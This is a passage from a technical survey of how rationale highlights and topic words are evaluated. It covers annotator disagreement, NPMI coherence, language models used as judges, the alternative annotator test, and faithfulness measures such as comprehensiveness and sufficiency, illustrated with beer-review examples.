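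Graded highlights can mix the reasons for different labels. In one printed example, a post attacks supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech, while the third called it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". The third may have been reacting to the insult and the other two to the attack on a group. The graded model highlighted every word that any of the three had marked, which Muscato and colleagues count as capturing diversity. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3, roughly the reverse of the annotators' choices. Keeping highlights for different labels separate, as Jakobsen and colleagues did, would avoid averaging the reasons for two different answers.

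Muscato and colleagues also had five people from different backgrounds rate the graded model's highlights for 40 posts, and found low agreement. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two people gave the highlight 4 out of 5 for plausibility, and the others gave it 3, 2 and 1. The joke depends on an implied stereotype, so no particular word is the obvious reason for calling it offensive.

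### How to score against graded highlights

A simple way to use graded highlights is to average the annotators' values for the words a model marks. In the earlier beer clause with three annotators, these values are 0.33 for "finishes", 1 for "sweet" and 0.67 for "clean". A model that highlights "finishes sweet" gets (0.33 + 1)/2 = 0.67, and one that highlights "sweet" and "clean" gets (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. Against the majority highlight, the two models' precision would be 0.50 and 1.00. The graded score is the average precision against each of the three annotators, so it rewards common choices but penalises unusual ones less than majority precision does.

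If we score each of the three annotators against the other two in the same way, the average is 0.75. The second model beats this human baseline just by picking the most popular words.

A "soft" metric can score an overconfident model above one that matches the spread of opinion exactly. Muscato and colleagues define soft accuracy for labels in their appendix as the sum, over all labels, of the share of people who chose the label times the model's probability for it. If two of three people choose "offensive", a model that predicts exactly 0.67 and 0.33 gets 0.67² + 0.33² = 0.56, while a model that is certain of "offensive" gets 0.67. The study also reports Jensen-Shannon divergence, which avoids this problem by measuring the distance between the human and model distributions. Lower is better, and the exact match gets 0 while the overconfident model gets 0.19.

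### Keeping disagreement or setting one standard

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues for keeping annotators' disagreement. Assuming a single correct answer makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", where people largely agree, but much less sense for "Is this comment toxic?". Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. A majority vote throws away information about which answers are reasonable, and dropping the disputed items wastes data and can make models worse. The main difficulty, which Plank acknowledges, is that researchers still have no good general way to separate variation from mistakes.

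The argument for a single standard depends on how the labels will be used. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one belief set out in the guidelines. They want researchers to choose explicitly between the two. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as a use for prescriptive annotation. A platform has to decide whether to remove a post, and its users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. If two moderators disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule has a gap, and the platform can fix both kinds of problem.

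A rule doesn't determine how ordinary readers interpret a remark, though. Even if the guidelines always counted carbonation as palate, some readers might still take the remark about "the look of it" as appearance.

How to handle disagreement about rationales depends on the claim being tested. If researchers want to know whether a model finds the sentences about palate, a single standard with multiple labels fits best, because most disputes are about definitions. The same goes for checking whether a moderation model highlights the words that break a specific rule. If the claim is that readers will find a highlight convincing, a majority highlight would hide differences between readers that are part of the answer.

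Keeping annotators' disagreements in the data also requires enough annotators, since even groups of three gave unstable results in the film review experiment. A study that has only two annotators will usually do better with a clear rule and a narrow question.

Whichever approach researchers choose, Plank urges them to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data. Nobody can recover the individual marks from a majority highlight.

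## Coherence scores and language models in place of annotators

Judging word lists and highlights well takes many people, and a team that changes its model every week can't recruit a new panel each time. Most papers therefore use a substitute, which for years was usually an automatic coherence score. More recently, many researchers have given the annotators' tasks to a language model. Either substitute needs evidence that its results roughly match human judgments.

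### Normalised pointwise mutual information

The most common coherence score is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. A program moves a window of, say, ten words over a large reference corpus and counts the share of windows that contain word x, word y, and both. For each pair of words,

NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

The fraction inside the brackets is how often the words occur together divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. Dividing by −log P(x, y) keeps the result between −1 (the words never occur together) and 1 (they only occur together).

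Suppose "carbonation" appears in 2 percent of the windows in a collection of beer reviews, "medium" in 3 percent, and both in 0.3 percent. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06 percent of the windows, so they occur together five times as often as expected by chance. Their NPMI is log 5 / −log 0.003 = 1.61/5.81 = 0.28. A list's score is usually the average NPMI over all its pairs of words, and a ten-word list has 45 pairs.

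Here are some other pairs, also with made-up numbers:

| Pair | First word | Second word | Both | NPMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| carbonation, medium | 2% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.28 |
| good, beer | 20% | 30% | 7% | 0.06 |
| smell, aroma | 5% | 6% | 0.15% | −0.11 |
| two rare technical terms | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.95 |

The last two rows show how the score can differ from a reader's judgment. A reviewer who has written "smell" has little reason to write "aroma" in the same sentence, so two words that obviously belong together can score below zero. Two rare terms that nearly always appear together score close to the maximum, even if most people have never seen either.

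### How the masker study used NPMI

Antognini and colleagues treated each aspect as a topic and scored its top words at six list lengths. On the full beer dataset, the best rival of the Multi-Target Masker was the attention model that handles all aspects at once:

| Words in the list | Masker | Attention model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.189 |
| 15 | 0.264 | 0.255 |
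| 20 | 0.348 | 0.273 |
| 25 | 0.477 | 0.332 |
| 30 | 0.410 | 0.401 |
| Mean | 0.295 | 0.252 |

The lists of 20 and 25 words account for 86 percent of the masker's lead. At ten words, the length that the two annotators saw in the word-marking test, the models are level. The scores also rise with length, which is odd because an average over pairs would normally fall as less typical words are added. On the hotel reviews, the masker's mean was 0.432 against 0.360, and it also led at ten words (0.251 against 0.218).

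The masker may have an advantage here unrelated to meaning. Its training favours long unbroken highlights, so many of its top words probably come from the same phrases, and words from the same phrase are likely to share a window. An attention model that picks single words from all over a review lacks this advantage, even if every word fits.

Antognini and colleagues justify the score by citing Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), among others, for the claim that NPMI matches human judgement most closely. Two of those three later summarised the work in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017). In the 2014 paper, Lau, Newman and Baldwin used NPMI to estimate how coherent people find a topic, and trained a program to find intruder words using several measures of word association. They also found a strong correlation between intruder results and coherence ratings, and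 suggested evaluating a whole model by averaging over its topics.

This is weaker support for the masker than it seems. The scores matched human judgement best when averaged over all of a model's topics, and a beer model has only four aspects to average. The human results came from eight annotators per topic. The topics came from older models such as LDA, and nobody had checked whether NPMI also tracked human judgement on word lists from neural networks.

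### When NPMI picks a winner and people don't

Hoyle and colleagues made that check for neural topic models in 2021. They first surveyed forty papers that introduced such models and claimed more coherent topics than earlier work. None included a systematic human evaluation, and nearly three quarters did not name the reference corpus used to compute their coherence scores.

They then trained LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM), on Wikipedia and on New York Times articles, with 50 topics each. ETM builds its topics from word embeddings. For each model they tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI, much as a developer would. Crowd workers took the hidden-intruder test and rated how related the words were in lists of ten top words, on a scale from 1 to 3.

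D-VAE had clearly the best NPMI scores, and LDA was a clear second. On Wikipedia, D-VAE averaged 0.256 over the top five words and LDA averaged 0.156. The human results were much closer together, with average detection rates of 0.7 to 0.8 and average ratings of 2.5 to 2.8. The two human tests also ranked the models differently, with D-VAE ahead in the intruder test and LDA ahead in the ratings. Researchers who relied on NPMI would have reported a large improvement that the human results don't support.

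For individual topics, NPMI had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the detection rate, depending on the corpora, and 0.34 to 0.48 with the ratings. One person's scores correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.75, so the weak match isn't just due to people answering at random. Counts from Wikipedia matched people's judgments best even for topics from the New York Times, whereas the 2014 study had found that the reference corpus should resemble the training data.

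The largest mismatches show what goes wrong. These four topics all come from the New York Times:

| First words of the topic | NPMI | Average rating | Found the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new york, new york city | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

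The second list is the property-listing topic from the earlier section on intruder tests. Its words appear together in many advertisements, which gives it an NPMI more than three times that of the list about city government. The score reflects a real pattern in the newspaper, but it is a poor predictor of how a reader will interpret the list. Beer reviews have a fixed form too, so a similar effect could easily raise the scores of a rationale model.

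Anyone using NPMI to choose between two models needs to know how often a difference in scores doesn't reflect a difference in human judgments. Hoyle and colleagues drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150, treated them as the output of two models, and tested both the automatic and the human scores for a difference. They repeated this 1,000 times. The best result came from comparing C_v, a metric related to NPMI, with the human ratings, where 19 percent of the significant automatic differences had no counterpart in the human scores. For NPMI, the share was 31 to 48 percent. When NPMI showed no significant difference, people's answers still differed significantly 47 to 78 percent of the time.

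Vocabulary is part of the explanation, since topics with higher automatic scores tended to have words that fewer people knew (a correlation of −0.29). But the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences after Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who didn't know the words. The same problem appeared later in Prouteau and colleagues' ranking of philosophy of science topics, where the most coherent model by C_v came last in the human evaluation.

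For the masker, a lead of 0.043 in mean NPMI is therefore weak evidence that readers would find its words more coherent.

### Language models that look for intruders

A language model can take the intruder test with almost the same instructions as a person. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces a new topic model, is a typical example. GPT-4 rated each topic from 1 to 3 and was asked three times per topic to find a planted word, with 20 topics for each topic model. If the detection rate is about 0.7 and the 60 answers are independent, the 95 percent interval is roughly ±12 percentage points. If the three answers for a topic always agree, it is ±20 points. Asking the language model more times per topic is easy, but it doesn't make up for having only 20 topics.

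The two tasks can also give different results. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares them on three collections of text, with 90 observations each from topic models trained in different ways. The rank correlation between the language model's ratings and its intruder accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. In the legal texts, for example, two ways of preparing the documents both gave an intruder accuracy of 0.62, but the average ratings were 2.53 and 2.36. Even a perfect correlation would only show that two automatic scores agree.

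Some of the best numbers for comparisons with people come from research on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split another network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually check whether a feature means anything by having a language model describe it and then testing the description. A bad result can therefore come from a meaningless feature or a poor description.

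Paulo and Belrose avoided descriptions by using the intruder test with highlighted passages described earlier. They tested 56 features from a small language model. The researchers did 10 to 20 trials per feature, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, did 50. The rank correlation between the researchers' detection rates and Claude's was 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five trials each, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's but only 0.69 with the other's.

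Claude also found fewer intruders than people did for most features. A correlation can't reveal this because, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out, a language model can correlate perfectly with human scores while being consistently too harsh or too lenient. Such a bias doesn't change how features rank, but a study that counts a feature as interpretable when its detection rate is at least 0.5 would report fewer such features with Claude as the judge than with a person.

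The choice of language model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found 27 percent of the intruders, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

### Trials that give the answer away

A judge can find the intruder from cues that have nothing to do with meaning. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, an August 2026 study of a protein model, measured several of these cues. Each trial showed five stretches of 33 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, with some amino acids highlighted in each stretch. In four stretches, the highlights marked where the feature was active. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the intruder among the five, and no people took part.

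The researchers centred every genuine stretch on the point where the feature was most active, so the middle position was always highlighted. If the intruder is given the same number of highlights at random positions, its middle is usually unmarked. A rule that used only the highlight positions, not the amino acids, could then find the intruder 80.4 percent of the time. When the researchers instead copied a real highlight pattern of the same feature onto the intruder, the rule's success rate fell to 20.4 percent, about the same as guessing.

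Paulo and Belrose also placed the intruder's highlights at random. How much this helped their judges spot the intruder depends on how regular the real highlights were. In a test of rationales, a model like the masker highlights unbroken phrases, so scattered words would stand out even to someone who can't read the language. Using real highlights for another aspect as intruders, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem if their length also matches.

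Copying the patterns didn't remove every cue. Claude found the intruder 48 percent of the time when the intruder's number of highlights was the odd one out, and 32 percent otherwise. It was also more accurate when the intruder came last (40 percent) than when it came first (28 percent). With random ordering, this position effect doesn't favour any feature, but it adds noise.

Over 5,640 trials, Claude was right 34.3 percent of the time. A rule that compared only the kinds of amino acid highlighted, ignoring everything around them, was right 36.3 percent of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the test with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with this rule. When the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the genuine stretches, Claude did no better than guessing. The test therefore mostly found features that respond to one kind of amino acid. The equivalent for beer reviews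 would be a judge that recognises palate passages because they all contain the word "mouthfeel". Claude had been instructed to consider the simplest explanation first, which probably contributed to this result.

In the same study, a limit on answer length nearly led to a serious error in the other direction. When Claude could write only 16 tokens per answer, it found 17 percent of the intruders for 20 control features, each of which responds to one known amino acid. With 512 tokens, it found 97 percent. Without these controls, the low score would have looked like proof that the features meant nothing.

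Another useful check is to score an untrained model. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for autoencoders trained on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, and found that the existing scores they tested did not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one. Their own method needs no judge because it uses images that people have already labelled with attributes, such as "striped belly" for a bird. It computes the F1 between the images with a given label and the images that activate a feature or a small group of features. They then subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder, because a larger set of features contains more accidental matches. Researchers could do the same for rationales by computing NPMI or a language model's intruder accuracy for the highlights of an untrained masker.

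### The alternative annotator test

Suppose a language model agrees with the majority of annotators 80 percent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how often a single annotator would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three human annotators and about 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled, and it works as follows:

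1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check who agrees better with the remaining annotators, the language model or the person left out. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Compute the share of items on which the language model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of the language model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
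5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and count how many annotators the model beats. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three beer experts decide whether each of 100 highlighted passages is about palate. With the first expert left out, the language model agrees better with the other two on 10 passages, the expert agrees better on 14, and they tie on 76. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.86 and the expert's is 0.90. The test subtracts a margin from the expert's share before comparing the two. With a margin of 0.2, the model passes the test (t = −3.3, p below 0.001), although it did slightly worse than the expert. With a margin of 0.1, the same answers do not give a significant result (t = −1.2, p = 0.11). Because the margin can decide the result, researchers should choose it before they see any answers.

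If there are only two annotators, leaving one out makes the other the only standard, and a model that shared this person's habits would look excellent. The model has to beat two of the annotators when there are three. The masker study's two annotators would therefore not have been enough to justify replacing them with a language model.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. GPT-4o beat 90 percent of the annotators on one of the easier tasks, judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews towards four aspects, which is close to the subject of beer reviews. But results could differ within a dataset. For images of skin lesions, all the tested models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. For summaries, most passed on coherence and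 relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. So if a model passed on the appearance aspect of beer reviews, that would not justify using it for palate.

The test is also hard to pass when people disagree a lot, because it is unclear who represents the group better. Calderon and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since a failure can alert researchers to vague instructions or unsuitable annotators.

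### Tests with changing annotators

Crowd workers often label only a few items each, so no fixed group labels everything. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the test for this situation. It needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from different people for each item. A program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the language model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed labels with alpha for the human labels alone.

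By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to 10 percent. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so the mixed labels need an alpha above about 0.56. The language model passes if it meets this condition in at least 95 percent of the resamples. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompting, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35 percent). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47 percent), but this figure somewhat overstates their performance because each model got several attempts at the same items. Results varied widely by task. All eleven text models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, while none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha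 of 0.90 and the best mixed labels reached 0.61.

One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a model that answers at random can pass the test when alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for an alpha of at least 0.2. The highlights that Sullivan and colleagues collected for film reviews have an alpha of 0.28 to 0.35, so they would narrowly qualify.

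### Topics, panels and what gets lost

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues applied the alternative annotator test to topic models in *ProxAnn* (July 2025). They replaced the intruder test with a task closer to how researchers use topics. An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, names the topic, and then judges how well seven other documents fit that name. The study covered 48 topics from three topic models and two collections of text, with at least three usable annotators per topic. No single annotator had judged enough documents for the test, so they combined different people's answers into artificial annotators.

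For individual documents, the larger language models were about as good as a randomly chosen person or better. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, did at least as well 57 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the task and the texts. Ranking whole topics was harder. Almost all the correlations between the language models' rankings and the human ones were below 0.5, but so were those between one person and the rest. NPMI's correlations with the human rankings were between −0.18 and 0.01, so it was no help. The same paper describes earlier results for language models in word-intruder tests as mixed, with ordinary coherence scores sometimes agreeing with people more than the language models did.

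Even a language model that passes replaces only one annotator. In the ProxAnn data, topics on which people disagreed tended to be too broad or to mix several themes, so disagreement between annotators is a useful sign of these problems. A single language model can't show such disagreement, and asking it five times mostly measures how consistent it is with itself.

Whether a language model agrees with human judgement can also depend on which people it replaces. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two existing panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers weren't answering at random, since their combined scores were reliable, and the experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' scores no better than the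 model's did. Beer reviews could well produce a similar split, because crowd workers and beer experts labelled the same kind of sentence so differently.

For a rationale model with four aspects, checking a language model separately on each aspect would take about 100 passages per aspect with three human labels each, or 1,200 answers. That is twice the 600-answer budget discussed earlier, so the check is worthwhile only if the language model then judges thousands of passages or many versions of the rationale model. For a single comparison of two rationale models, asking people directly is simpler.

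## What a match with human judgement leaves unknown about the model

Annotators, and language models that take their place, see the text and the highlighted words but not the computation behind the prediction. Two classifiers that highlight the same words therefore get the same score, even if only one of them uses those words.

Human highlights may also be an imperfect record, even of how the annotator decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

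### A classifier that relies on the wrong word

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a beer's palate rating is positive. In its training data, people who drank their beer from the tap nearly always gave high ratings, so the classifier learned to rely on the word "tap". A separate program, trained to imitate human highlights, explains the predictions. In the review "From the tap at the brewery. Thick creamy body with soft carbonation", it highlights "thick creamy body".

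All three words are in the sentence about palate, so precision is 100 percent, and most annotators would call the highlight sensible. Here is what happens when we give the classifier altered versions of the review, with made-up numbers:

| Text the classifier receives | Probability of a positive rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full review | 0.90 |
| Without "thick creamy body" | 0.87 |
| Only "thick creamy body" | 0.55 |
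| Without "tap" | 0.58 |
| Only "tap" | 0.86 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when we remove the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when we keep only those words. DeYoung and colleagues define them as

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlight alone)

where p is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, a little confusingly, a low sufficiency score. "Thick creamy body" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. For "tap", the figures are 0.32 and 0.04. So "tap" explains this prediction much better, although its precision against the human labels is zero.

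The two kinds of score also come apart on real data. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the words of film reviews, all applied to the same trained classifier. They removed or kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and averaged the results:

| Method | Match with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
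| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on many altered versions of a text. It matches people hardly better than random scores do, but it comes first on both measures of faithfulness. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven ERASER datasets, while attention matched people better on five of them. On the other two, LIME also matched people better, so plausibility and faithfulness don't have to conflict. LIME may have an advantage on comprehensiveness because it finds important words by altering the text, much as that test does.

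### How human highlights score

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied these measures to the human highlights themselves, using six datasets and four types of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The human highlights often scored poorly. RoBERTa was the most accurate model overall, but on five of the six datasets the human highlights were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. A model whose highlights matched the annotators' exactly could therefore still score badly for faithfulness.

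Some of the low scores come from the highlights and others from the model or the measure:

- **Missing information.** One claim gives the year in which the album *No Way Out* came out. The annotator's highlight leaves out the album's title, so the model can't use it to check the claim.
- **Spare evidence.** A Wikipedia comment contains two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. Without it, the model is just as confident because the other attack is still there.
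- **A rule the model hasn't learned.** Annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences. That is a good reason, but the model couldn't reach its prediction from those two words.
- **A preferred answer.** A model that predicts "no attack" for an empty text needs no evidence for that answer. Highlighting nothing then looks perfectly sufficient.

To correct for preferred answers, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the "null difference", which is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on an empty one. With sufficiency defined as above, their correction amounts to

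normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both limited to between 0 and 1, and higher is now better for each. In the beer example, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. "Thick creamy body" gets about 0.08 for comprehensiveness and 0.13 for sufficiency, while "tap" gets 0.80 and 0.90.

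On the Wikipedia comments, the correction removed the high sufficiency of the nearly empty "no attack" highlights. On FEVER, it evened out comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the original gap came from the model's bias. But if a model is almost as confident on an empty text as on the full one, the formulas divide by a number close to zero and the results become unstable. Researchers still use the corrected measures. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), for example, applies them to a classifier for cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

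The correction doesn't help when the text contains redundant evidence. When Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the human highlights, sufficiency fell slowly for film reviews, because reviewers make the same point several times. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that the model used the highlighted words but also had other evidence.

A model can lose confidence without giving worse answers. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, RoBERTa's confidence fell by an average of 0.15 in probability when it saw only the human highlights, but its accuracy rose. Both measures also kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so a small difference between two models may be due to when training stopped.

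### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain itself by listing the words that mattered to its answer. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared such prompted explanations with attribution methods, which calculate each word's importance from the model's attention or gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input). They tested five models on three datasets: e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another; FEVER; and short biographies of medical staff.

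For the three open models, they also masked the marked words and counted how often the predicted label changed. They called this share the flip rate. Each method could mask at most as many words as the annotators had marked. These are two of the results after fine-tuning, as F1 with human highlights / flip rate, in percent:

| Words marked by | Llama-2, e-SNLI | Llama-3, medical biographies |
| --- | --- | --- |
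| Prompted explanation | 44.3 / 33.0 | 59.8 / 16.1 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 46.6 / 46.7 | 41.7 / 15.2 |
| Input × gradient | 46.4 / 46.0 | 46.7 / 18.8 |
| Random choice | 26.5 / 26.7 | 22.0 / 0.9 |
| Human annotators | – / 50.0 | – / 22.3 |

On e-SNLI, prompting and saliency match people almost equally well, but their flip rates, which measure faithfulness, differ by 14 points. With 300 test items, the 95 percent interval for this difference is about ±8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the biographies, prompting matches people 13 points better than input × gradient does, but its flip rate is slightly lower, apparently by three texts out of 112.

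Fayyaz and colleagues measured the match with people on explanations of the correct label, but they measured the flip rate on explanations of the predicted label. The two numbers therefore come from slightly different highlights and aren't perfectly comparable.

Masking the words annotators highlighted had the largest effect in most of the fine-tuned settings. These models seem to have learned to use much the same evidence as people do, in which case a good match with people would be a good sign. But we know this only from the masking test.

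Before fine-tuning, the flip rate was useless on some datasets. Llama-2 answered "entailment" for more than 80 percent of the e-SNLI items, and masking the entire text changed none of its answers, so no explanation could have scored well.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, came to a different conclusion about prompting. The latest version of their study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, and adds new annotations for claims about climate change. Three people marked the evidence for or against 104 claims in 520 statements from Wikipedia. The models' agreement with people depended heavily on the task:

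| Texts | Kappa between model and people |
| --- | --- |
| Film review sentences in English | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles, evidence of physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| News articles, evidence of abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

The news articles come from a dataset about forced labour. The low agreement on climate claims looks less bad given that the kappa among the three annotators was only 0.36.

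Brandl and Eberle then masked words step by step in the film reviews and news articles. Overall, masking the words from the models' explanations lowered the models' confidence at least as much as masking the annotators' words, especially over the first 10 percent of the text masked. The words in a model's explanation can therefore differ a lot from the words people choose and still affect its answer. Attribution methods did worse on the first few words masked, partly because they often picked formatting, such as the marker that opens a text.

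The order of masking may explain part of the conflict between Brandl and Eberle's results and those of Fayyaz and colleagues. Brandl and Eberle tested which of the words chosen by people and by the models' explanations reduced confidence most when masked, and masked those first. For the attribution methods, they used each method's own ranking. Masking the models' words in random order had a much weaker effect. Brandl and Eberle also included only correct predictions, while Fayyaz and colleagues kept the wrong ones. Whether prompting or attribution is more faithful therefore remains open.

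### Tests that don't remove words

Removing words is a questionable test for language models in general. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer when the text becomes unnatural, or change its answer because a comma is missing. In the last two cases, a removed word can look important even though its meaning played no role.

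Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, instead inserted a random adjective or adverb into a text and checked whether the prediction changed and whether the model's explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention inserted words more often when those words change the prediction than when they don't.

If 20 of 100 inserted words change the prediction, and the explanations mention 10 of these 20 but only 8 of the other 80, the correlation between changing the prediction and appearing in the explanation is 0.42. Explanations that repeat the whole text would mention all 100 words, so they wouldn't show which ones matter. Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were more faithful by this measure. For the beer classifier, researchers could insert "from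 the tap" into reviews that don't mention it and check whether the predictions change while the highlights stay the same.

A third approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tried this with 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a smaller model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation, and predicted its answer to the second. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions for three models:

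| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Important passages, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent writing probably makes an explanation more convincing to readers, but it did little to make the model predictable. The result for single words is weaker evidence about ordinary rationales, which are usually longer.

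Even this test partly measures how much the reasoning reveals about the passage and the question. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the benefit didn't come from information about Llama. Sun points out that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and calls validating them an open problem.

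### Explanations can change the annotator's mind

Human judgements become harder to interpret when annotators see the model's explanation first. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate answers to common-sense questions on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). "Plausibility" in this study means how likely an answer is, not how good a highlight is. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it, and people saw either or both. The study collected 3,000 new ratings, five for each combination of answer and argument:

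| Question set and answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social situations, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

The same answer scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with an argument for it than with one against it. But correct answers were rated lower with an argument for them than with no argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. Different raters may also explain part of the drop, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. This doesn't affect the comparison between arguments for and against.

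Highlights contain no argument, so they may influence annotators less than an argument would. But they direct attention, and an annotator who sees "thick creamy body" already marked has little reason to look at "tap". This could affect datasets like the one in *LIME-LLM* (2026), where a language model produced the highlights and two people verified a sample of them. On sentences that test grammar, the two reached an alpha of 0.64. Some of this agreement may come from both having seen the same highlights.

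Researchers can avoid the problem by having annotators mark the text before they see any model output. If the task is to verify highlights, researchers can include some highlights from the wrong part of the text as controls.

### When a match with people is what matters

For some uses, faithfulness hardly matters. Someone who wants to find the remarks about palate in a hundred beer reviews needs highlights in the right place, and precision against human labels measures whether they are. The reader can check each highlight against the review without knowing how the model chose it. DeYoung and colleagues say more generally that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use.

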